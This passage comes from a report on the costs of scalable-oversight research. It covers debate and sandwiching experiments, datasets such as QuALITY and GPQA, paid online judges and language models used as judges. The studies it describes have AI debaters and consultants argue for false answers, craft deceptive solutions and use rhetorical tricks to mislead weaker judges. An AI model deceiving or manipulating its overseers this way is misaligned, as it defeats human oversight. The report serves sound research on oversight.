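Open-weight models have therefore mostly solved the problem of access. A university group can now obtain a capable model and change its behavior, though it still needs computing power and skilled engineers. Neither of the 2026 projects repeated the New York experiment with human judges and a model trained to mislead them.

### When the model catches up with the experts

Better models also make sandwiching harder, because the experts have to stay ahead of them. Elasky and colleagues abandoned an extended version of HumanEval because their models had already reached the highest score its answer key allowed. Only two years earlier, the first New York pilot had used functions from the original HumanEval. As models improve, researchers have to find harder questions or hire better experts, and $100 an hour may not be enough for the few people who can still correct the model.

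Cotra anticipated this and suggested three ways to continue. Researchers could give ordinary people and hedge fund analysts the same AI assistance, have each group train a model to pick stocks, and test whether the ordinary people's model does as well as the analysts'. This keeps the comparison, but the analysts would be very expensive participants. Researchers could also use hindsight, training one model on which stocks actually rose over the following year and comparing it with a model trained by assisted people who lacked that knowledge. Market data would then replace the expert's answers at no cost, but researchers would have to wait a year to check new predictions. More speculatively, they could build interpretability tools to examine why a model makes its choices. Cotra suggested developing such tools on AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person, to see whether professional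 players could learn something new from it.

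## The lack of standard datasets as a rival explanation

Debate and sandwiching experiments need questions that are difficult in a particular way, as well as judges and debaters. If nobody had collected suitable questions, university groups might have avoided the subject even when they could afford the participants.

### What the questions have to provide

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list nine requirements for a debate task. Experimenters must know the right answer, the wrong one must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge also needs some facts to check. If only the debaters saw how a coin landed, for example, no argument can help the judge decide whether it came up heads. There must also be enough questions for statistical significance, which is harder to reach when researchers compare many versions of the rules.

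The other requirements are about realism and fairness. The full argument should be too long for the debate, and human liars shouldn't give themselves away, for example by their tone of voice. If possible, the questions should resemble real work and test known human biases.

Some of these requirements conflict, because questions with undisputed answers are often easy and questions with a tempting wrong answer are often disputed. Irving and Askell compared the problem to research on forecasting, where assembling a large set of good questions was much of the difficulty.

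Ordinary benchmarks, the question sets that researchers use to compare models, usually fail at least one requirement. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, supplies only correct answers, and its solutions are only a few lines long. Most reading tests used passages that people can finish in a few minutes (Pang, Parrish et al., *QuALITY*, 2021), so a judge could simply read the passage. NarrativeQA used whole books and film scripts, but many of them are famous, and its free-text answers are hard to score.

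Professional exams are harder, but their answer keys may be unreliable. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians answer each of 319 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA. On 97 of them, neither clinician chose the official answer. The researchers had picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong according to the key, so the key is probably more reliable across the full benchmark.

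### Why adversarial examples were easier to study

Research on adversarial examples had standard datasets from the start. An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, altered to make a model misclassify it. In the usual version of the problem, the attacker may change the image only within a small fixed limit. The defender's score is the percentage of test images the model still classifies correctly.

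*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 overview of the field, explains that a small enough change to a photograph can't turn a cat into a dog, so the altered photograph keeps the original's label. Once people have labeled a photograph, researchers can test any number of attacks and defenses on it without paying anyone again.

*RobustBench* (2020) ranks defenses on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. On its leaderboard, a defense from a 2018 conference scores 44.04 percent and one from October 2020 scores 65.87 percent. Any group can run the same test on a new defense and see where it ranks.

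Security researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The university continued the list with an automatic classifier and had added 2,806 papers by September 2026. The 164 oversight papers counted earlier appeared at only three conferences, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but the counting method alone can't explain a difference this large.

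A standard dataset can attract a lot of work without directing it at the right problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) credits the measurable rules of the field's standard game with making follow-up papers easier to write. It also warns that few real security problems resemble the game, which its inventors intended as a toy problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that models trained to do well at the game, by ignoring small changes to handwritten digits, became worse at noticing changes that turned one digit into another.

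This comparison doesn't separate the effect of datasets from the effect of cost, because research on adversarial examples had free test data and also needed no participants. The 2016 version of scalable oversight is a better test. It had standard tasks with known scores, but few groups took it up. A lack of datasets can't explain the slow start on that version, though it could still explain the slow start on debate and sandwiching.

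### QuALITY and its timed readers

QuALITY became the usual source of questions for debate experiments, although Pang and colleagues at New York University presented it as a test of whether language models could understand long documents. They wanted questions that a careful reader could answer but someone skimming the text could not.

They hired 22 writers through Upwork, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Of the 169 people who applied, 37 completed a paid trial that took about two hours. Two writers read each passage and independently wrote ten questions about it, with four possible answers per question. The passages were mostly science fiction stories, along with magazine articles and other nonfiction.

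Other people, recruited on Mechanical Turk, then tested every question in two ways:

1. Five people read the question and had 45 seconds to find the answer. The text disappeared after 40 seconds, which left five seconds to choose.
2. Another three or five people read the whole passage without a time limit. They answered the question, said whether it had a single best answer, and picked the most tempting wrong one.

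Pang and colleagues called a question hard if most timed readers got it wrong but the untimed readers could answer it. Writers earned $12.50 per passage plus $1.20 for each hard question, averaging about $21 an hour. Untimed readers earned about $16 an hour, half of it from bonuses for agreeing with the majority.

The team kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions, and 3,360 of those were hard. To measure human accuracy, they gave a sample of the questions to new readers, whose majority vote was right 93.5 percent of the time. The best model at the time scored 55.4 percent. The timed readers improved with practice, from 39.5 percent accuracy in the first round to 58.4 percent in the last, so the boundary between easy and hard questions was not entirely fixed.

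Each question in the final set cost $9.10, including the cost of discarded questions, for a total of about $61,000. Writing a question cost $2.10, so most of the money went to checking.

QuALITY suited debate because hiding the story from the judges gave the debaters an advantage without requiring experts, and because the wrong answers had already misled real readers. Bowman, who worked on both QuALITY and the debate experiments, called it the group's primary testbed. The null results of 2022 and the positive result of 2023 both came from this question set, which made it easier to see that the change in the rules mattered.

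This approach is cheap because it makes tasks difficult by hiding information, but that is also the source of its main weakness. Recchia and colleagues warn that success on such tasks may not carry over to problems that need specialized knowledge.

### GPQA and the price of expertise

The NYU group built its next dataset, GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), to fix this weakness. Bowman wanted questions on which "smart, careful, well-resourced judges still need to rely on the debaters". The dataset contains multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by people with PhD-level training. The GPQA paper says the dataset's difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

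An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could then revise it before a third expert tried. Three people trained in other sciences also attempted it, with unlimited use of Google, because the makers wanted questions that people outside the field would find difficult. GPT-4 with a search tool got 39 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

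*Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a post on an NYU research blog by one of GPQA's makers, reports that the dataset cost about $120,000, not counting the author's own salary, and that experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. The post estimates that each question took 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of two experts to check, and 20 minutes for each of three non-experts, which comes to two hours, or about $200.

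The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes on each question, partly out of interest and partly because of large bonuses for right answers. The bonuses were important because people who aren't trying can get even easy questions wrong.

Even the experts who checked the questions were right only 65 percent of the time. In a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the writer, they later identified their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74 percent:

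0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.74

Up to 26 percent of the questions may therefore have been flawed. The "Diamond" subset contains only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. Dividing the cost of the whole project among the subset's 198 questions gives about $600 per question, more than 60 times the cost of a QuALITY question.

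Higher pay would have bought more checking, and the author could imagine costs reaching six or seven figures. But the people with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs and don't need extra income, so GPQA also relied on their interest in evaluating AI. The author thought a shortage of people willing to do difficult organizational work was the main obstacle to benchmarks like GPQA.

### Paying once for questions and repeatedly for judges

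A dataset is mostly human labor that somebody has already paid for. Questions can be reused in any number of studies, but judgments usually can't. The total cost of k studies that share a dataset is:

Total cost = D + k × J

D is the cost of building the dataset, and J is the average cost of one study's participants. QuALITY cost $61,000, about 13 times the $4,700 estimated earlier for a full round of online judging, including screening and fees. Without sharing, the questions would have been the largest expense in the cheapest kind of experiment. But at least six of the debate and sandwiching studies since 2022 have used QuALITY, and its cost divided equally among six studies is about $10,000 each.

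The lack of datasets is therefore partly a problem of cost. A group that could easily pay judges in 2019 might not have been able to pay for thousands of questions as well. But a single experiment doesn't need thousands. A study with 256 debates and 256 consultancies can use the same 256 questions for both, as long as no judge sees a question twice.

| Type of question | Cost per question | Cost of 256 questions |
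|---|---|---|
| Long stories, at QuALITY's price | $9.10 | $2,300 |
| Expert science, at GPQA's rough price before filtering | $200 | $51,000 |
| Expert science, at GPQA's price per Diamond question | $606 | $155,000 |

The first figure is somewhat low for a small project, which would spread the cost of recruiting writers and building software over fewer questions. Even at several times that price, a university could have paid for its own story questions. Expert questions were a much larger expense, and at the Diamond price they would have cost more than a round of debates between expert debaters.

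Incentives made the problem worse. A group that builds a dataset pays all of D, while every later group gets the questions for free. The builder's main reward is recognition, which depends on how many others use the dataset. In 2019 very few researchers were running oversight experiments, so a dataset useful only to them would have brought little recognition.

QuALITY and GPQA avoided this problem because they were also useful for comparing models. But *Safetywashing* (2024) found that models' scores on these benchmarks correlate with their general ability, at 88.8 percent for QuALITY and 77.7 percent for GPQA. It concludes that a higher score on either mainly reflects a more capable model, and that a developer could wrongly present that score as progress on safety.

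This is a fair objection to using the scores as a measure of safety. It is weaker against debate experiments, where researchers hold the models fixed and compare two ways of supervising them. The overlap may even have made the datasets worth building, since many more researchers had a use for them.

### Newer datasets with marked errors

Knowing which answer is right is enough to score a judge, but it doesn't show whether the judge had a good reason for the choice. A judge may reject a flawed solution because it sounds unsure, and this habit would fail against a more confident liar. Recchia and colleagues therefore had people mark where the errors were, and released five datasets:

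| Dataset | Subject | Size | People who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics and science | 95 questions | The research team |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 319 questions, 222 of them rated reliable | Two clinicians per question |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | 452 arguments | Two or three experts per argument |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry and physics | 191 questions | 20 experts, 17 of them with PhDs |
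| Python650 | Programming | 648 problems | Two programmers per problem |

For GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution to each question, and an expert tried to make the error subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. The experts changed 165 of the drafts. The dataset gives debate researchers convincing wrong arguments, which had been hard to get from models in the New York code debates.

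Recchia and colleagues call accurate error labels "expensive and time-consuming to produce", and their own work supports this. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. If two clinicians each answered all 319 questions at that speed, they would need about 308 hours in total, which would cost about $31,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour. The experts also disagreed often. In 479 of the 2,383 sentences in the surgical arguments (20 percent), one reviewer found a problem and the other did not.

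*Confirmation bias*, the 2025 study of people questioning GPT-3.5, used questions from the same four fields as CELS. Carro and colleagues wrote their own for their 2026 debate experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. They needed statements that followed from a broader belief to test whether a debate about one claim changed people's minds about related ones, and existing benchmarks aren't organized this way.

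Their 100 pairs show that a small team can do without a standard dataset. But when each team writes its own questions, readers can't tell whether two studies disagree because of their rules or their questions.

Some researchers use games instead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues that measured oversight in four games, including Mafia, in which some players secretly work against the others. Experimenters know who has which role, so they don't need experts to write an answer key. Of the four games, Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength between the supervisor and the system, but success rates in all four fell as the system grew stronger.

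### A common score for different methods

Researchers can use the same questions and still be unable to compare their results. Debate experiments usually report how much more accurate judges are after a debate than after a consultancy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this measure doesn't generalize to other methods of oversight.

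Their main example is a method in which the AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When the researchers let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of GSM8K problems, it chose the right one more than 90 percent of the time. The judge would therefore be right just as often, even though nobody was supervising the model.

They also consider consultancy too weak a baseline. If debate beats it, this may only mean that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

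Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much an AI system gains by telling the truth. They call this the agent score difference:

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

To calculate it, researchers run the method twice. In the first run the system argues for the true answer, and p_true is the probability the judge then assigns to that answer. In the second it argues for the false answer, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false one. The two probabilities come from different conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1.

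If a judge believes the honest system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the score is zero. A negative score means the judge is more likely to believe the lying system than the honest one.

The team released software for running such tests and tried it on 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. GSM8K includes only correct answers, so the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the wrong ones. It drafted at least three for each problem and refined the most plausible one. The team also replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which avoids infinite scores and makes 2 the maximum.

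| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but its advantage over no help was small. With the squared-error version, a judge who answers alone scores 4p − 2, where p is the average probability given to the right answer. GPT-4o mini's score of 1.24 therefore means that it already gave the right answer an average probability of 81 percent. The same formula applies when two identical debaters write at the same time, and it gives 85 to 86 percent. The judge had little to learn about grade-school math, which is the problem Irving and Askell's requirements were meant to prevent.

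The consultancy results are more striking because judges did much worse after questioning a consultant than after reading a single argument, and also worse than when they answered alone. If this holds for other judges and harder questions, debate won some earlier comparisons because the baseline was unusually harmful. But the experiment was small, and its models lied only because the researchers told them to. A system that deceives without being told to might do it differently.

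Even in this experiment, Sudhir and colleagues chose most settings based on cost and on which models they could get research credits for. Their benchmark also solves only part of the dataset problem, because users have to supply questions with known answers.

Sudhir and colleagues presented the work as a poster at an ICLR workshop in 2025, and adoption since appears limited. *Confirmation bias* mentions their criticism of consultancy. Carro and colleagues cite the paper for its idea of giving tools only to the debaters, but their 2026 study still measures judges' accuracy and uses consultancy as the baseline.

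### Whether papers followed the datasets or the models

QuALITY is the best evidence that datasets mattered. The dataset appeared in December 2021, and the two NYU debate studies with human writers followed in 2022. These studies didn't depend on better models, because people wrote all the arguments. But several of the same researchers worked on the dataset and the debate studies, so their interest in the subject could explain both. QuALITY therefore doesn't show that a new dataset draws in groups that weren't already interested.

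MMLU, the set of exam questions used in the first sandwiching experiment, is evidence against this explanation. It had been public since 2020 and was already a standard test for models. Yet when Bowman and colleagues asked human participants to answer its questions in 2022, they believed they were the first to do so. The questions and the participants had been available for two years, but a model good enough to help people answer the questions was much harder to get.

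GPQA also came out before language models were good enough to debate its questions. When Bowman presented it in 2023, he said that full demonstrations with AI debaters "will need to wait for better LLMs". Hiring scientists to debate the questions instead would have meant paying for experts again.

Both datasets were public by July 2024, but having good questions available had not been enough to attract many other groups. That month, *Safetywashing* reported that scalable oversight was popular with some researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but had seen "limited engagement from the broader AI research community".

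The growth in safety papers after 2023 is hard to attribute to datasets either, because the counts cover every branch of the field, including adversarial robustness, which had standard datasets all along. More capable models better explain an increase this broad, though funding and public attention also grew over the same period. Datasets probably had more influence on which oversight experiments people ran. Debate researchers used questions about short stories for years because those were the ones available, while expert questions were expensive to write and soon became too easy for the best models.

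## Paid online judges for debates between AI systems

When language models write the arguments, researchers don't have to pay the two debaters, who account for two thirds or more of the wages in a debate between people. Researchers also avoid most of the scheduling, because they can generate a debate before the judge logs on. They do have to pay to use the models, although AI companies often give academics free credits.

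### A thousand hours of judging

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement on a much larger scale than the NYU group had. Akbir Khan of University College London led the project, with co-authors from Anthropic, the AI safety organizations Redwood Research and FAR AI, the company Speechmatics, and MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. A UK research council, charitable funds and MATS supported the researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave them access to models through their academic programs.

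As in the NYU study, judges answered questions about QuALITY stories they couldn't see. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word. Each debater wrote 16 versions of an argument. Another copy of GPT-4 Turbo, which couldn't see the story either, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge.

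| What the judge saw | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |

The team recruited 30 judges through Pareto and paid them $35 an hour, including for training. The judges made 6,476 judgments in more than 1,000 hours, which implies at least $35,000 in wages, or about $5.40 per judgment. The final test used only 953 of these judgments, so its share of the wages was about $5,200. The remaining $30,000 or so paid for training, selecting the judges, seven pilot experiments and some follow-up tests. Reusing the finished design could therefore cost another group much less than developing it did.

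Human debaters would have made this program far more expensive. Roughly 6,000 of the judgments followed a debate or a consultancy. If half of those sessions had used two human debaters and the other half one human adviser, their wages would have added about $180,000 to the cost, assuming as before that each person worked for one hour at $20 an hour.

The pilots were also quick. One that tested new instructions for the debaters began a day after the previous pilot. The human experiments started on November 9, 2023, and the last results came in on January 26, 2024, whereas the NYU group had needed about seven months to collect its data. The supply of questions became a limit instead. A judge who has read a debate about a story already knows something about it, so each judge could see each story only once. After removing unsuitable questions, the team had 200 left for all the human experiments.

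### Why the result differed from NYU's

The NYU group had found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 argued. Better debaters probably don't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because the first pilot by Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 without the 16 drafts, and debate still beat consultancy. The NYU sample was also so small that its result is consistent with anything from a 15-point disadvantage to a 10-point advantage for debate.

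However, judges were less accurate when weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, wrote the arguments. In a tournament of 20 debaters with model judges, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the true answer more than the side with the false one, so judges became more accurate as debaters improved. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because no one argued against the consultant when it was wrong.

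Judges who questioned the debaters after each round were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript, contrary to what the NYU pilots had suggested. If finished transcripts are good enough, researchers could reduce the cost of future studies by checking transcripts in advance and showing the same one to several judges.

Accuracy in debates rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent when the team pooled up to six judgments on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones. Six judgments cost about $32, compared with $5.40 for one. That is affordable in an experiment but a lot to pay for every answer used to train a model.

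The contribution of the arguments themselves is less clear. In a survey during the pilots, 81 percent of the judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also found that a model judge was more accurate with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. That agrees with the NYU null results of 2022, in which written arguments added nothing to well-chosen quotations. Debate may help mainly because each side has a reason to find the evidence that the other side leaves out.

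### Nine hundred sessions on COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues, led from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), chose claims on which people already had opinions. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. The claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim and could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. Judges stated their opinion, asked questions over three rounds and then gave a verdict.

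After quality checks, the team kept 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in the debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in the consultancies. Consultants did the most harm when they argued against a judge who had started with the right answer. In 140 such sessions, about half the judges switched to the wrong answer.

Debate's ten-point advantage may partly reflect who the judges were. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the team then invited the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge the debates. The debate judges were therefore more practiced, and the least careful had been excluded. Judges' initial accuracy was similar in the debates and the consultancies, so the debate judges probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at questioning an AI system. The advantage was 15.2 points for judges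 with mainstream views and 4.7 for skeptics, and the second figure could be due to chance. The published version by Rahman and colleagues adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

The COVID-19 sessions that the team kept took about 164 hours. If judges earned the screening rate of about $16 an hour, those sessions cost an estimated $2,600, or $3,500 with Prolific's fee. Screening 650 people to find the judges cost another $1,973.33, more than a third of the total of about $5,500.

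The actual cost was probably higher, because the team discarded incomplete sessions and those that judges finished suspiciously fast. If it discarded 27 percent of its sessions, the same share of participants that Carro and colleagues lost, and paid for all of them, the total would be nearly $7,000, still only a fifth of what Khan and colleagues spent on wages.

### A cheap test of rhetorical tricks

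Researchers can also use online judges to look for weaknesses in debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), all at Brown University, had AI debaters accuse different suspects in a detective story that the judge hadn't read. The team then had a model rewrite one side's arguments using one of four tricks: making them longer, adding jargon, including logical fallacies, or anchoring the judge to information from early in the debate. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

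The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The sample was large enough to show an overall effect but too small to compare the tricks, none of which had a statistically significant effect on its own. The typical effect of such tricks may be smaller, because the team first tried the rewritten debates on six language models and kept only those that swayed at least one model toward the side using the trick and moved none the other way. The team thereby avoided paying people to read rewrites that had no effect.

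About half the judges identified the culprit, no better than guessing between the two suspects. They were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the study used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may just have been easier.

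Prolific participants received $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. With 400 participants, judging cost between $1,800 and $2,000, or at most about $2,700 if the platform's fee was again one third. Brown's ethics board decided that the study did not formally count as human-subjects research, so it didn't need a full review. A university group can therefore sometimes avoid much of the usual delay and expense.

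The table compares these studies with two others that paid people to judge AI output. *Confirmation bias* shows what happens when lay judges do longer and more specialized work, although it did not test a full debate.

| Study | Judges | Pay | Task | Led from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 21, selected from 30 | $35 an hour | Questions about hidden stories, about 9 minutes each | University College London |
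| Rahman and colleagues | 68, of whom 51 judged debates | About $16 an hour for screening | COVID-19 claims, about 11 minutes each | UCLA |
| *Confirmation bias* | 192 in the first experiment, 106 in the second | £18.16 for about an hour in the first | Law, medicine and Lojban, with about 20 minutes of research per question in the second | Modulo Research |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | Averages of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour | One debate or consultancy about little-known science and technology | University of Buenos Aires and others |
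| Liu and colleagues | 369, after 31 exclusions | $4.50 for 15 minutes, plus a possible $0.50 | One debate about a detective story | Brown University |

### Short tasks and judges without expertise

These experiments are cheap partly because the tasks are short and the judges need no special knowledge, but the work that most needs oversight may take hours to check. We calculated earlier that a comparison of debate with consultancy needs 512 judgments. The next table shows what they would cost in wages if each took longer or if the judges were experts.

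| Time per judgment | Judges at $16 an hour | Experts at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | $1,500 | $9,400 |
| 1 hour | $8,200 | $51,200 |
| 3 hours | $24,600 | $153,600 |

A three-hour judgment by an expert would cost about a hundred times as much as the shortest task paid at the lower rate. Replacing human debaters with AI therefore makes short experiments very cheap, but long ones with expert judges remain too expensive for many academic budgets.

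The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* used 106 freelancers hired through Upwork in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. This comes to about 1,700 hours of research, which would cost $34,000 at an illustrative $20 an hour, nearly as much as Khan and colleagues' whole series of experiments.

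The extra time didn't produce good oversight. Participants with the list were right 73 percent of the time, those without it 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone 75 percent. After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. More hours from the same people probably wouldn't have helped much, because they didn't know what to look for.

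Hidden stories avoid this difficulty, since anyone can understand a relevant quotation. But the approach requires quotations that software can verify. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Other fields would need another source of evidence that the judge can trust, such as simulations for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

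In earlier tests, the same team tried debate without a hidden text, using GPT-4, a 2023 model, as both debater and judge on ten standard question sets. Debate did worse than letting the model answer alone on nine of the ten. On GPQA's hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively. In the Buenos Aires study, which used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, debate without a hidden text did improve human accuracy, so the hidden text may matter less as debaters improve.

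Using lay judges is easier to defend than using the short tasks, because the judge is supposed to know less than the system. But a company would probably ask a programmer, not a random member of the public, to supervise an AI system that writes software. A programmer might notice flaws that a lay judge would miss, or be misled by different arguments. Cheap experiments can show whether a method works at all and expose some of its weaknesses, but someone still has to test it with the people who would use it.

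### Attention checks and judges' own use of AI

Most platforms pay by the task, so online participants can earn more by working fast. Liu and colleagues accepted only people with a perfect approval rate for previous work on Prolific. Their software showed the debate one turn at a time and made judges wait before moving on. They excluded anyone who failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. This removed 8 percent of participants, so the checks added little to the cost.

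Khan and colleagues spent far more on selecting judges. Candidates trained for a week on easier questions, for which they saw the right answers, and then answered hard questions for another week without feedback. In real oversight nobody has the answers to the hard questions, so instead of keeping the highest scorers, the researchers removed the quarter of the judges who agreed least with the others, along with anyone who wrote poor explanations. When the researchers later checked the answers, the judges who agreed most with the others were generally also the most accurate.

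Selecting judges for agreement works only when most judges are right. If most fall for the same trick, as OpenAI's labelers may have done when they preferred copied sentences, the researchers will remove the few who noticed it. Strict selection also makes the results less representative of ordinary judges.

Training can also introduce problems. The team had shown judges a score meant to reward honest statements of confidence, but many judges concluded that they should always claim maximum certainty. The researchers removed the score and paid the judges for another one to two hours of practice at estimating probabilities. This cost between $700 and $1,500, far less than repeating the experiment.

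The judges were carefully selected but still made careless mistakes. The team read the transcript of every debate that judges got wrong in the final test. In a quarter of these debates, the judge had misread something or missed important evidence, and in another 4 percent the judge had clicked the wrong answer by accident. The most common cause, present in 67 percent, was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, so better debaters would have prevented more errors than better attention checks.

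Judges may also ask a chatbot for help. A person who pastes the transcript into one can still pass a comprehension question, wait out a timer and submit a well-written explanation. A bonus for correct verdicts gives judges another reason to do this. In its second experiment, *Confirmation bias* told participants not to use tools such as ChatGPT, but researchers can't tell from an instruction alone how many people followed it.

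Judges' accuracy before the debate provides some indirect evidence about whether they cheated. The QuALITY stories that Khan and colleagues used are freely available online, so judges could have looked them up or asked a model about them. But judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for people who had read the story. Few of them can have been cheating in early 2024. Other researchers can make the same check cheaply by asking for an answer before the debate begins, as Rahman and colleagues did.

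This check can't detect a judge who answers honestly at first and then asks a model to evaluate the arguments. If many judges did this, the experiment would measure the model's judgment instead of theirs, even though the researchers had paid for human judges. The researchers could compare the online results with those from a small group supervised in a laboratory, but this would bring back some of the scheduling and delay that online recruitment avoids.

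## Language models as judges, and whether they can stand in for people

Online judges spoil a human experiment if they secretly paste the debate into a chatbot. Many researchers now use chatbots as the judges instead of hiring people. This is far faster and cheaper, but it only provides evidence about people if models and people judge debates in similar ways.

### Software in every role

The usual design is a sandwiching experiment without participants:

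1. The experimenters choose questions with known answers and hide the answer key from the judge.
2. A strong model takes the expert's place. It argues for one answer, or two copies of it argue for opposing answers.
3. A weaker model takes the place of the person with limited knowledge. It reads the arguments and gives a verdict, often as a probability.
4. A program compares the verdict with the answer key.

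*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) examined whether models like Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. The debater and the judge both started as versions of Claude 2, and only the debater could read the QuALITY story. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's.

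The debater earned a reward for making the judge more confident in its answer, while the judge learned from the right answers to the training questions. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, which saw no arguments, stayed at about 67 percent. The arguments raised the judge's accuracy by about 6 points before training and 11 points afterward. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan listed experiments with people among the next steps.

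OpenAI researchers removed the arguments as well as the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label examples and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how far the student surpassed its teacher:

Gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level model as the teacher, a training method that reinforced the student's own confident answers brought it close to GPT-3.5's level on standard language tasks. But ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

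Burns and colleagues consider this approach complementary to scalable oversight, in which the supervisor interacts with the stronger model to produce better labels. They also warn that a future model may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's mistakes. If so, experiments with model teachers would overestimate how well human teachers would do.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger comparison of debate and consultancy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Although DeepMind is one of the richest laboratories, the researchers write that they used models instead of human judges "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed".

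The team used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and four models of different strengths judged them. The study took about 5 million model calls, roughly 4,300 per question. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but on most other tasks it had little or no advantage over the judge alone. Changing the number of turns or letting the judge reason at length made little difference.

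Kenton and colleagues (2024) also let the adviser in a consultancy choose which answer to defend. The judge was equally likely to accept the adviser's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones. The researchers suspected that judging a debate was unfamiliar to the judge models, which had mostly learned to answer questions directly. They wanted studies with human judges for comparison.

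### About a cent per judgment

In 2023, AlpacaFarm's simulated labelers cost 1.2 cents per evaluation label. Khan and colleagues paid people about $5.40 per judgment, and an 11-minute judgment at $16 an hour costs $2.93. At these prices, a human judgment costs roughly 240 to 450 times as much as a model's. Debates are longer than the answers that AlpacaFarm's labelers compared, but models of the same ability have since become cheaper, so about a cent per model judgment is still a reasonable guess.

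At that rate, the 512 judgments needed to compare debate with consultancy cost about $6, versus $1,500 in wages for online judges. Researchers also don't have to recruit judges or run attention checks, and they can get results for a new set of rules the next day.

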